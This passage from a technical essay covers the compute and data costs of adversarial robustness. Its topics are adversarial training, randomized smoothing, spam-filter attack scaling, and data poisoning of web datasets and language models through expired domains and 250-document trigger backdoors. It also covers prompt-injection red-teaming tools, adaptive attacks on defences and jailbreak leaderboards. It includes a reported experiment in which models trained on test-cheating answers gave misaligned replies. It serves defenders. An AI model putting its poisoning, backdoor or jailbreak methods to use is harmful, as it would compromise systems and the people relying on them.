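The rule slightly overstates the compute required. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, counted the arithmetic operations and found that training with ten attack steps took about 9 times as much compute as ordinary training, not 11. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes when it produces gradients for the parameters, but only about as much as one when it produces them for the image alone. An ordinary update is therefore equivalent to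 about three forward passes, and an attack step to about two. Ten attack steps are equivalent to 20 forward passes, and their loss function adds 7, for a total of 27. By the same count, seven-step training with a plain loss takes a little under 6 times as much compute as ordinary training.

Raff and colleagues give a much higher figure, writing that training a robust model can easily be "100 times to over 1000 times as expensive computationally", and cite a paper by Mądry and colleagues. That paper states no such multiple, and its settings imply multiples of 8 and 41. Reaching 100 through attack steps alone would take about 99 steps per update. For adversarial training as researchers usually do it on small photographs, the sources support a multiple of roughly 6 to 11.

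Training a robust model can still take hundreds of times as much computation if it also needs more data. The best model that Bartoldson and colleagues trained processed 500 million images during training, while an ordinary run of 200 passes through the CIFAR-10 training set processes 10 million. For the same network, 50 times as many images with 9 times the computation per image requires 450 times the computation in total. Raff and colleagues' range is therefore plausible for a company that wants the most robust model anyone knows how to build, but most of the increase comes from the additional data.

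### Cheaper training and how it fails

Training with one attack step instead of seven reduces the computation to about twice that of standard training. A network that Mądry and colleagues trained this way classified 95.1% of images correctly under the one-step attack but 0.0% under the multi-step attack, because it had learned to resist only the particular alterations used in training.

Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, reduced the computation in a different way. A single backward pass can produce the gradients for both the image and the parameters, so their method uses each pass to strengthen the attack and train the model. It trains on each batch several times in a row and makes correspondingly fewer passes through the whole dataset. As *SORA* (2026) explains, it also carries alterations over from one batch to the next, because the same alteration often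 works on many images. Shafahi and colleagues reported that the method achieved robustness comparable to that of multi-step training, ran 7 to 30 times faster than other strong methods, and took almost no more computation than ordinary training. The last comparison depends on which ordinary training run is used. *Fast is better than free* (2020) points out that the "free" method still took over 10 hours on CIFAR-10, when ordinary training could be finished in minutes.

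*Fast is better than free* went back to a single attack step but started it from a random point. This was even faster and often worked, but in some runs robust accuracy suddenly dropped to zero partway through training, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that plain one-step training ended at 0.00% robust accuracy unless it was stopped early, compared with 50.48% for ten-step training. A single step treats the loss as if it rose in a straight line, which is accurate only close to the image. The random start helps because it makes the average alteration smaller. When the permitted change doubled to 16/255, one-step training with a random start reached 22.24% robust accuracy, compared with 30.65% for ten steps.

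The collapse does not show up in standard accuracy. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) compares four one-step methods on CIFAR-10. At a permitted change of 8/255, the plain method had the highest standard accuracy, 84.89%, but a robust accuracy of zero. The best robust accuracy among the other three was 42.43%. All four methods worked at 2/255, and two of them collapsed at 10/255.

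In November 2026, *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* reported that a leading fast method still collapsed in half of its runs. At that rate, a defender needs two training runs on average, plus a strong attack to find out which of them worked. With an added safeguard, none of four runs collapsed, and the models had an average robust accuracy of 50.45%. Four runs is a small sample, but the result suggests that fast training can now produce a model at least as robust as the 2017 one with some reliability. The only better model in that comparison came from a multi-step method that used several times as much compute.

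### Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 since 2017

In 2018, Schmidt and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of 47%, about the best available at the time, and a standard accuracy of 87%. The network's robust accuracy on its training images was about 50 points higher. It had learned to withstand attacks on photographs it had seen, but this did not fully carry over to new ones. A gap like this is typical when there is too little training data, as their theorems would suggest.

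Much of the later progress did come from more data. Generative models trained to imitate CIFAR-10 can produce as many new labelled pictures as anyone wants, and by 2023 researchers had used tens of millions of them to push robust accuracy to 71%. Bartoldson and colleagues then studied how best to spend a given amount of computation. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic images, and fitted a formula for the loss under attack:

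$$L(p,n) = \frac{A}{p^{a}} + \frac{B}{n^{b}} + E$$

Here $p$ is the number of parameters, $n$ is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the runs. (In the full version, $B$ and $E$ also depend on how realistic the synthetic images are.) The first term shrinks as the model grows and the second shrinks as the data grows, but $E$ stays the same however large either becomes.

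The formula showed that earlier record-holding networks were too large for the number of images used. With the same amount of computation, a network less than a third the size of a recent record-holder was about one point more robust. By also increasing the computation to over $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations, Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71% robust and 93.68% standard accuracy.

They also used the formula to predict that, with more compute, robust accuracy would level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ operations, close to a billion times as many as their best run. That would take 25,000 of the fastest processors of 2024 about 3,000 years. An extrapolation this long could easily be wrong in its details, and a better training method would change the formula's constants. But it makes a strong case that more compute alone will not solve the problem.

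The benchmark itself may account for some of the remaining errors. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 reviewed the 2,629 attacked test images that the best network had misclassified, and judged that 727 no longer clearly showed the labeled object. Some of these convincingly showed a different object. If people would have classified all the other images correctly, average human accuracy on the full attacked set would be about 90%, where the formula levels off. Without the 727 images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and the human figure to 96.46%.

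Three colleagues are a small sample and not an impartial one. Still, their result qualifies Yang et al.'s argument about the distance between classes in CIFAR-10, since a small alteration can apparently make people see some photographs as another class.

The highest robust accuracy on RobustBench, the field's main public leaderboard, is slightly higher again, at 75.28%, with 93.6% standard accuracy, as listed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026). The model uses a method from *MeanSparse* (2024), which modifies a network after adversarial training. The method blocks small variations in the network's internal signals around their average values, leaving an attacker less to exploit. The leaderboard models in Bunzel's comparison all date from 2024 or earlier, and a better one may exist elsewhere. On the figures available, robust accuracy has risen from just under half of the test images to about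 three-quarters, against an attacker who can make only very small changes to them.

### What robust models lose on ordinary images

Papers on robust models usually report standard accuracy without giving the accuracy of a comparable ordinary model. Bunzel made this comparison for the 186 robust models on the leaderboard. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255, the robust models were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate than ordinary models of the same or a similar design. On ImageNet, with changes half as large, the average loss was 8.5 points. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, it was 17.5 points.

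For about half of the models, no figure was available for the exact design, so Bunzel used a related design for the comparison. Leaving these models out makes little difference on CIFAR-10 but narrows the gap on CIFAR-100 to 14 points.

On images that nobody has tampered with, the most robust models do somewhat better than the average robust model but still make many more mistakes than the best ordinary models. The leading robust model on CIFAR-10 misclassifies 6.4% of these test images, about 13 times the best ordinary model's 0.5%. The gap has narrowed over the years, mainly because robust models have improved while the best ordinary ones were already close to perfect.

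### Guarantees from random noise

These robust accuracies all come from tests with particular attacks, so a better attack could lower them. Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that no change to the input within stated limits alters the model's answer. Exact verification provides this guarantee but becomes impractical for large networks. Randomized smoothing provides it for a network of any size by changing how the system makes predictions.

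The system adds random noise to every pixel value, drawn from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. It runs the model on many noisy copies of the image and returns the most common answer. Suppose that the model would give this answer on a share $q$ of all possible noisy copies. An attacker who moves the image by a distance $r$ also moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by $r$. The old and new clouds overlap, which limits how many answers can change. In the worst case, the share falls to

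$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(q) - r/\sigma\big)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. The answer keeps its majority as long as this share is above one-half, that is, as long as

$$r < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(q)$$

The distance $r$ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. On a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white, changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 is a distance of 1.74. With $\sigma=0.5$, a guarantee for this distance requires $q$ to be at least 99.975%. Establishing that with 99.9% confidence requires running the model on about 27,000 noisy copies, even if it gives the same answer on every one, while an ordinary prediction requires a single run.

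With stronger noise, the guarantee requires fewer copies. About 165 would be enough with $\sigma=1$, but noise that strong hides most of the picture, and few models could still recognise it. A weaker guarantee also requires fewer copies. For a distance of 0.5 and $\sigma=0.5$, 40 unanimous copies are enough.

Adversarial training adds no computation when the finished model runs, whereas smoothing multiplies the computation needed for every prediction. Smoothing is also harder to apply to a spam filter than to an image classifier. Adding noise to pixel values is simple, but there is no equally natural way to add noise to the wording of a message, or to measure how much a spammer has changed it.

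### Attack and defence budgets for language models

A provider can turn a language model into a spam filter by training it a little further on labelled messages. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) did this with Pythia and Qwen2.5 models of 7.6 million to about 14 billion parameters. Six of their seven tasks, including spam filtering and judging whether a film review was positive, had two possible answers. In the seventh, the model had to refuse harmful requests. They tested three attacks, each of which added a short string to the text. One tried strings at random, one used the model's gradients to find a string, and one searched without gradients.

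Size alone did not reliably protect models. On film reviews, the gradient-based attack almost always succeeded against the smallest Pythia model but less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million.

Adversarial training helped models of every size. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked 200 examples, mixed them with earlier attacked examples and clean ones, and trained the model on 1,000 examples from the mixture. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack success rate (here, the share of correctly classified texts that the attack caused the model to misclassify) from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds reduced it to below 5%. Accuracy on ordinary text usually stayed the same or improved, whereas accuracy on photographs had fallen, possibly because the text attacks left the original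 text intact and the model only had to learn to ignore the addition.

The experiments also show how the attacker's costs respond to the defender's. For Pythia models on the spam task, Howe and colleagues measured how much computation an attacker needed for a 2% success rate after different amounts of adversarial training. With both quantities on logarithmic scales, the results for each model lie roughly on a straight line, which corresponds to

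$$C_{\text{attack}} \propto C_{\text{defence}}^{\,s}$$

where $s$ is the slope of the line. If $s$ were 1, doubling the computation for defence would double what the attacker needs. The slopes were below 1 for every model size. Suppose, for illustration, that $s$ is 0.5. Doubling the defence then raises the attacker's requirement by a factor of only 1.4, so an attacker who also doubles the effort succeeds more often than before. To double the attacker's costs, the defender has to spend four times as much.

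A slope below 1 means that the defender's computation has to grow faster than the attacker's, but it doesn't show which side uses more at any given moment. The provider trains its filter once for all messages, while the attacker in these experiments searched for a new string for each message. A spammer who found one string that worked on many messages would also spread the computation across them. On the spam task, an attack that used a millionth of a model's original training computation succeeded about half the time. Adversarial training that used a hundred-thousandth of the original computation cut this to under 10%.

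Larger models reduced the attacker's advantage because they took more computation to attack for the same amount of computation spent on defence. If this trend continued, attacking a large enough model would take more computation than defending it. Howe and colleagues present this as a possibility, but the largest model they adversarially trained had 11.6 billion parameters.

### Larger models against a fixed attack

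Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, used the data that Howe and colleagues had released to ask how the cost of defence grows with the size of the model. Canale registered the method publicly before looking at the results, which rules out choosing the analysis to suit the answer. The main analysis covers eight Pythia spam filters with between 7.6 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For each one, Canale recorded the computation that adversarial training took to bring the success rate of a fixed attack down to 10% and keep it there, without losing more than two points of accuracy on ordinary messages. This cost grew as

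$$C_{\text{defence}} \propto p^{\,0.60}$$

where $p$ is again the number of parameters. The 95% interval for the exponent runs from 0.42 to 0.78. A model ten times larger thus needs about four times as much computation for its defence, or between 2.6 and 6 times allowing for the uncertainty. The original training of a Pythia model costs ten times as much when the model is ten times larger, so the defence takes up a falling share of the total. It went from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest.

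The estimate may be too low. Howe and colleagues gave the small models up to 60 short rounds against slowly strengthening attacks, and the largest only five, which probably made the small models seem to need more compute to defend than they did. Among the four smallest models, which all had the same number of rounds, the exponent could be anywhere from −0.37 to 0.87. On the other three tasks that Canale analysed, the estimates ranged from 0.35 to 0.49.

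Canale's finding is compatible with the attacker having an advantage at every model size. Canale compared models of different sizes against an attack fixed at 128 search steps, whereas Howe and colleagues' slopes describe what happens to one model when both sides increase their effort. A mail provider that switches to a filter ten times larger needs about four times as much adversarial training to withstand the same spammers. If the spammers then double their effort, the provider has to more than double its own, whichever filter it uses.

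The fixed attack also takes more computation on a larger model, because every search step involves running the model. With ten times the parameters, the attack's 128 steps take about ten times the computation, while the defence takes four times. The attacker's computation therefore grows faster with model size than the defender's, which is consistent with the shrinking attacker advantage that Howe and colleagues observed. This only burdens attackers who run their own copy of the model. If an attacker sends test messages to a provider's filter instead, the provider pays for the computation.

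### The price of a successful attack

We can learn little about a model's security from an attack's success rate without knowing how much computation the attack used. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measured how many arithmetic operations per harmful request an attacker needs to get answers to half of the requests. They compared three attacks on Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. The attack that needed the most computation took 20 trillion operations on the 0.5-billion-parameter model and 400 trillion on the 7-billion-parameter model, an increase by a factor of 20. For the attack that needed the least, the number rose from 8.2 trillion to 22.8 trillion, a factor of only 2.8. Attackers can choose their method, so the smaller factor is a better measure of how much protection the larger model offers.

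Further training did not always increase the computation needed to break a model. For one model with 8 billion parameters, the least demanding attack took 9.2 trillion operations before any safety training and 52.4 trillion after training on example answers. After two later stages, which developers use to improve the answers further, it took 25.7 trillion. In another model family, the two less demanding attacks needed slightly more computation to break a version with dedicated safety training than to break the ordinary version. The most demanding attack reached a 50% success rate on the safety-trained version within its limit of ten steps, but not on the ordinary one.

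Ehghaghi and colleagues' totals are small, even though they include the work of the target model and of a second model that judged its answers. On a single graphics processor, the most demanding attack took roughly one to three minutes per request, and the less demanding ones took less than 20 seconds. An attacker using an online service wouldn't have to supply all of this computation, but would face account fees and the risk of being blocked, which the totals leave out. Meyers (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis mainly on image classifiers and other detection systems, likewise found that attacks are often quick to generate and that this gives attackers a computing advantage.

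### Attacks missing from the training

The costs so far are for a defender who knows roughly what the attack will look like. Howe and colleagues also tested attacks that differed from those used in training. Models trained against strings at the end of a message resisted a weaker attack of the same kind. When the attacker placed the string slightly earlier, 90% of the way through the text, the larger models kept most of their protection, while the smaller ones lost more. When the string came at the beginning, no model of any size was reliably protected.

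Training on a weak attack, random strings, was even less effective. Canale found that none of the models trained only on random strings reduced the success rate of the gradient-based attack to 10%. The best results were between 15% and 35%, so the experiments don't show how much of this training would have been enough.

The robust accuracies on photographs are also limited in scope. Nearly all of them are for changes of up to 8/255, so they are little guide to how a network would perform against an attacker who rotates a picture or puts a sticker on the object. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained on handwritten digits remained accurate under attacks within the permitted range, but its accuracy dropped sharply soon after the changes exceeded that range.

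Howe and colleagues also worked mainly with classifiers, most of them far smaller than the language models that companies sell. They expect that the developers of the largest models combine adversarial training with other defences, such as separate models that screen inputs and outputs. The experiments did not measure the costs of those other defences. They are fairly close to the real task of a spam filter, though.

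## Experiments on training data that an attacker can tamper with

Robust training usually takes more data than standard training, and the cheapest way to get more data is to collect it from strangers. Companies scrape the web, buy examples from contractors or, like the mail provider, accept labels from any user who clicks a button. Some of these labels are wrong, but an ordinary deployment can still work. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) points out that large networks tolerate a lot of random error, and that noisy data can even help them with unfamiliar inputs. If some users mark a newsletter as spam by mistake, many others mark similar newsletters correctly, and the errors largely cancel.

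An attacker's errors don't cancel out, because they all push the model toward the same mistake. Suppose a spammer gets 250 messages containing the same rare phrase into the provider's 100,000 training messages, all labelled legitimate. No other message contains the phrase, so nothing in the data contradicts the false labels. Testing on held-out messages won't expose the problem. If the engineers set aside a random tenth of the messages, about 25 of the poisoned ones end up in the test set, and a filter that has learned the backdoor classifies them all as legitimate, which the test counts as correct.

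### Buying a share of a web dataset

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues asked whether an outsider could in practice get bad examples into widely used datasets. Many image datasets are too large, or legally too awkward, to distribute as files, so their maintainers publish a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. Some of the domain names have since expired, and whoever registers one controls what later users download from it. At 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 of its 400 million captioned images, for $60 a year.

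To find out whether anyone still downloaded the ten datasets they studied, the researchers registered a few expired domains for each, served no images and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. New datasets were exposed too. On the day COYO-700M came out, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that an attacker could have bought for under $1,000, because collecting the image links had taken nearly a year.

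Then they measured the attack's effect on a private copy of LAION-400M. They replaced 1,000 images, 0.00025% of the total, without changing the captions. All the images were on sites that would have cost $1,000 in total to buy. In 60% of trials, an image model trained on this copy misclassified a picture chosen in advance. Attacks meant to make a safety filter flag a chosen picture as unsafe succeeded more than 90% of the time.

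Wikipedia is vulnerable in a different way because developers train on periodic snapshots of it. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but if a snapshot captures a page before they repair it, the bad text stays in that snapshot permanently.

### A fixed number of poisoned documents

Earlier experiments on language models generally assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. Under that assumption, large models would be safer, because they train on more text and the attacker would have to supply more poisoned text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The standard amount of training text was 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned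 documents through the text to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and otherwise behave normally.

The attack failed with 100 documents. With 250, it worked on models of every size. It worked about as well on the largest models as on the smallest, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000. The smallest models trained on 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion, which gives shares of

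$$\frac{420{,}000}{12\ \text{billion}} = 0.0035\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{420{,}000}{260\ \text{billion}} = 0.00016\%$$

If the attack had needed 0.1% of the training data, poisoning the largest model, which has 13 billion parameters, would have taken about 155,000 documents instead of 250. An attacker might be able to place far more than 250. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text is open to manipulation, which would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a common dataset for training language models. That is more than a thousand times the share that was enough to poison the largest model.

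A defence that limits the proportion of bad text fails against an attack like this. If a developer accepts a dataset once checks suggest that no more than 0.01% of the text is bad, the smallest model's dataset could still contain about 700 poisoned documents and the largest model's about 15,000, when 250 are enough to attack either model. The developer would have to tighten the limit every time the dataset grew, because adding clean text lowers the percentage without removing any poisoned documents.

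Random inspection is also impractical. If clean documents are about as long as the poisoned ones, one document in 619,000 is poisoned in the largest dataset. Reviewers would have to read nearly 1.9 million documents for a 95% chance of encountering a poisoned one. At a minute each, this would take 31,000 hours, or about 15 years of full-time work for one person. The same check on the smallest dataset would take about 1,400 hours.

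The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in fine-tuning, the further training that turns a raw language model into a product. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests unless they came with a trigger. The attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples when they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

These experiments don't show that 250 documents would compromise a commercial model, because developers put a raw model through several further stages of training, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives them. In a separate experiment, continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Both backdoors trigger simple behaviours, and a subtler one might take more documents. The defender also has the advantage of moving second, since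 an attacker has to commit to the poisoned documents before training, while the developer can inspect the data and the finished model afterwards.

### When clean data strengthens the poison

In those experiments, additional clean data did little to stop the attack. Clean data can also make an attack work. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found this in *Homeopathic Learning*, using Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They told one copy of the model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to prompts that mentioned the name Michael. The lists contained no German, but earlier research had shown that a model can pick up a trait from another copy's output even when the output is unrelated to the trait.

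A second copy, fine-tuned on the 5,000 lists, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. After training on the mixture, the model answered in German 72.0% of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. The same number of training steps on the poisoned lists alone produced no German, so the longer training did not explain the change. Without clean lists, even 20 times as many poisoned lists produced German answers at most 4% of the time.

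The effect was weaker for harmful behaviour. In another experiment, the poisoned examples were answers that cheated on a stated test, as standing instructions asked. A model trained only on these examples gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions under the same instructions, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model. When four-fifths of the examples were clean, the rate was 15.7%. The pattern was stronger in a small classifier of handwritten digits. On test digits that had never carried a white patch in training, adding the patch caused the classifier to misread 9.8% as a 7. This rose to 60.5% after the researchers added 9,000 clean digits to the training data.

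Clarke and colleagues explain this with a regression model. In the poisoned data, the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name) always occur together, so either could account for the trait. Training attributes the trait to the task, which is the more prominent feature, and an ordinary question about something else then brings out no German. Clean lists without the name rule out the task as the explanation and leave the trigger. With $n_p$ poisoned and $n_c$ clean examples, the fraction of the trait that appears in response to the trigger is

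$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

$q$ measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for the same task. The constants $a$ and $c$ reflect how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the illustrative values $a=50$ and $c=1{,}500$, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give an $L$ of 3%. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task raises it to 76%, while adding unrelated examples leaves it at 3%. This matches the number experiment, where replacing the clean lists with general instruction data produced no German. The formula doesn't account for a smaller model, Gemma-3-4b, which learned the trait without any clean data once there were about 50,000 poisoned lists.

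A company that buys data in batches might train a small model on each batch and look for bad behaviour. A batch could pass this test and still create a backdoor when mixed with the rest. The company therefore has to test models trained on the full mixture, and retest whenever the mixture changes, without knowing which trigger to try. Removing names, tags and templates that distinguish one source from another may take less work. Removing the names eliminated the German answers in all nine settings that Clarke and colleagues tried, but they have not tested this defence against an attacker who chooses a different feature. They also used small language models and did not study training from scratch.

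### What it costs to protect the data

Recording where each training example came from takes little work if it starts on the first day of collection. A mail provider that logs which account supplied each label can delete all the labels from an account that turns out to belong to a spammer. Without the log, it would have to relabel the whole collection.

Raff and colleagues' proposal to sign labelled data also takes little computing power. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anyone alters the file, and a signature adds proof of who approved it. If the provider signs each message together with its label, it can detect a later change to either one, or a swap of labels between messages. An ordinary computer can sign 100,000 pairs in under a minute, and the signatures take up a few megabytes. Someone has to keep guarding the signing key and making sure that every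 program checks the signatures before using the data. Two of the older face datasets in the study by Carlini and colleagues came with hashes, but nearly all available download programs ignored them.

Hash checks discard more harmless data when images stay on other people's websites, because site owners resize and re-encode pictures for innocent reasons. By August 2022, about 183 million of LAION-400M's 408 million images had changed since the November 2021 release. A strict hash check would have discarded at least 45% of the dataset. Carlini and colleagues looked at a few thousand of the sites involved, including the 700 with the most changed images, and none of the sites appeared malicious.

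Signing doesn't protect against data that was already bad when it was signed. The spammer's 250 messages had false labels when they reached the provider, which would sign them along with the rest. Similarly, the hash of a vandalized Wikipedia snapshot will still match, because the vandalism was there when the hash was computed. For snapshots, Carlini and colleagues recommend holding back recent edits until trusted moderators have had time to reverse the bad ones, or visiting pages in a random order so that vandals can't time their edits. Holding edits back means training on slightly older text.

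To catch false labels at the start, the provider can have several people label each message. Suppose that attackers make up 5% of the labellers and always lie, that honest labellers make no mistakes, and that the provider assigns messages at random. With one label per message, about 4,500 of the 90,000 training messages get a false label. A majority vote of three reduces this to about 650, and a vote of five to about 100. At ten cents a label, one label per message costs $9,000, three cost $27,000 and five cost $45,000, whereas users' clicks had cost nothing. Voting also can't help when an attacker tampers with the content but the label is correct. Clarke and colleagues mention attacks on image classifiers in which every poisoned picture has its correct label.

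A provider that keeps old copies of its data and model can restore them after an attack. Storing 100,000 messages is easy, but the five billion images listed in LAION-5B take up several hundred terabytes, and privacy or copyright law may forbid keeping some of them. Restoring an old copy also means paying for another training run and losing whatever the filter has learned since. And the provider has to know which copy is clean, which is hard to tell if an attacker has planted a backdoor that nobody has used yet.

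Automated screening can reduce the reading that makes random inspection impractical. Suppose a program caught every poisoned document and wrongly flagged only one clean document in a thousand. In the largest dataset that Souly and colleagues used, it would flag about 155,000 clean documents along with the 250 poisoned ones, and checking them at a minute each would take about 2,600 hours. Discarding them all unread would take much less work and lose only 0.1% of the text. However, it is hard to build a program that detects new kinds of poison. Gibberish is easy to spot, but a list of numbers written by a model under secret instructions looks like any other list of numbers.

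### Poisoning outside the laboratory

The researchers in all of these experiments poisoned their own copies of the data. Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs of real attacks by searching for websites that had changed both their owner and their pictures since a dataset came out. They found one among the sites hosting more than ten images in CC3M, a dataset of about three million images. Its new owner was a domain speculator who served an advertisement in response to every request. They found none in LAION-400M, and in 2023 they knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset.

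The search is weak evidence that nobody has tried, because it covered two datasets and one method of attack, and a backdoor is meant to go unnoticed. Attackers do have the means. Criminals already buy lapsed web addresses to spread malware and steal data, and vandalism on Wikipedia is common. But the experiments leave out much of what a real attacker would have to do, such as get the documents past a developer's filters, make the backdoor survive later training and profit from it. Raff and colleagues rate poisoning as unrealistic. A spam filter is probably more exposed than a large language model, because spammers have an obvious reason to corrupt it, can supply labels directly and can see the results as soon as the provider retrains.

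### Examples of attacks as training data

A defence that learns from attacks needs attacks to train on. For photographs, adversarial training computes them during training. For an assistant that reads email, someone has to find working prompt injections. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes existing red teaming as a bottleneck because it doesn't scale. OpenAI trained a model to search for attacks automatically. Such tools can produce thousands of working attacks, but a larger collection isn't always a better training set.

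*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes a comparison by university researchers, who ran two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the same small model on 560 practice tasks. PISmith found 7,132 working injections and RL-Hammer found 4,282. The researchers retrained the model on each collection and tested both versions with three unfamiliar attacks. The most successful attack made the version trained on PISmith's larger collection follow the attacker's instructions in 19 of 40 tasks (47.5%), compared with 11 (27.5%) for the other version.

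The researchers attributed this at least partly to repetition. A tool that finds a working trick tends to reuse it in new wording, so the model learns to resist little besides that trick. Both tools had checks to encourage variety, but the checks measured differences in wording, which RL-Hammer could satisfy by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. Repetition can't be the whole explanation, because both collections stopped adding much variety early on. The difference of eight tasks out of 40 could be partly due to luck, and the researchers had picked tasks on which simple attacks already worked. However, the larger collection also produced the weaker defence in three of the four setups they tried.

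In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) added repetitive attacks to a training set of hand-written ones. The added attacks came from RL-Hammer and clustered around two templates. The model got better at resisting the kinds of attack it had trained on, but the success rate of an unfamiliar kind rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

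Variety matters because an attacker can choose the technique. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AutoPI*, express the robustness of a model as a minimum:

$$R = \min_c R_c$$

where $R_c$ is the share of attacks that the model withstands when the attacker may use only techniques of class $c$. If training raises this share from 50% to 99% for one class and leaves it at 50% for another, $R$ stays at 50%, however many thousands of examples went into the first. Howe and colleagues' spam filters had a similar gap when the attacker moved the string to the start of the message.

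The best support for choosing variety over volume in training examples comes from a jailbreak study that Damianakis and Psounis cite. With the size of the training set fixed, models resisted unfamiliar attacks better when the examples covered more techniques. To encourage variety directly, He and colleagues gave the attack tool an extra reward for techniques that were new to its collection. They trained a new defender on the attacks from each of five phases. Between the first phase and the last, the success rate of an unfamiliar attack fell from 50% to 20% with the reward, but rose from 20% to 25% without it. The reward seems to have helped, although the run that used it ended at the same 20% success rate at which the other run began.

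A varied set of successful injections takes longer to find. Damianakis and Psounis compared two ways of searching for injections that worked against an open model, Qwen3.6-35B, with 529 attempts per scenario. A search that kept refining one strong starting attack succeeded in 67.0% of scenarios, using 20 of the 34 techniques in their catalogue. A search through the whole catalogue succeeded in only 42.9% of scenarios but used 31 techniques. The narrow search had found all 20 of its techniques by attempt 100. The broad search had found 24 by then, and found its last seven over the remaining 429 attempts.

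Researchers also have to decide whether two attacks use the same technique. Comparing their wording takes little computation but is misleading, so He and colleagues used one language model to summarise how each attack worked and another to assess how far known techniques explained it. This adds several computation steps for every example.

The computation can be modest. The whole broad search took 96 processor-hours, though Damianakis and Psounis did not train a defence on the results. But as a model gets better at resisting injections, each new example becomes harder to find. The broad search succeeded in only 6 of 97 scenarios against Claude Haiku 5.5, a more robust commercial model.

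## Tests of defences against attackers who adapt

Claude Haiku 5.5 withstood most of Damianakis and Psounis's attacks, but these all came from one program using a single catalogue of techniques. An adaptive attacker, who knows which defence is in place and changes method to defeat it, might do much better. Since 2018, researchers have repeatedly adapted their attacks to break defences that had looked nearly perfect against a fixed set of attacks. Testing against adaptive attackers is among the larger parts of the work of securing a model.

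### Why a fixed set of attacks misleads

A fixed test set can measure standard accuracy adequately but not security, even if it consists entirely of attacks. Suppose the provider collects 1,000 spam messages that got past earlier filters, and its new filter blocks 990 of them. The attack success rate on this collection is 1%. But a spammer who discovers one of the ten messages that still get through can send it a million times, with a success rate close to 100%.

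The engineers could reach a perfect score by training the filter on the last ten messages too, but that would only show that they had fitted it to the collection. Holding some attacks back for testing helps less than with ordinary mail, because the held-back attacks often use the same few tricks as the rest, as with PISmith's repetitive prompt injections.

Researchers working on image classifiers learned early that defences can fail when attackers adapt. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner retested nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted. They defeated six completely and a seventh in part. All seven had stopped the usual attack by making the model's gradients useless to an attacker, but altered images that fooled the model still existed. The other two defences, both forms of adversarial training, held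 up.

Two years later, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, defeated all 13 of the newer defences they examined. Adaptive testing had become customary by then, and the inventors of these defences had tried it themselves, but not well enough. Inventors have a conflict of interest, since a successful attack on their own defence ruins the paper. *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, reported that 12 defences for language models also failed adaptive tests, though developers had presented most of them as near-perfect.

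### What an adaptive test takes

The tester's skill makes a large difference. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) compared an expert's choice of attacks with a random choice, testing the flagship models of July 2026 on 360 requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks. A program assembled 1,000 random combinations of 67 jailbreak components, most of them adapted from public sources, and an experienced red-teamer assembled another 500. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it got usable answers to at least 75% of the requests in one of five subject areas.

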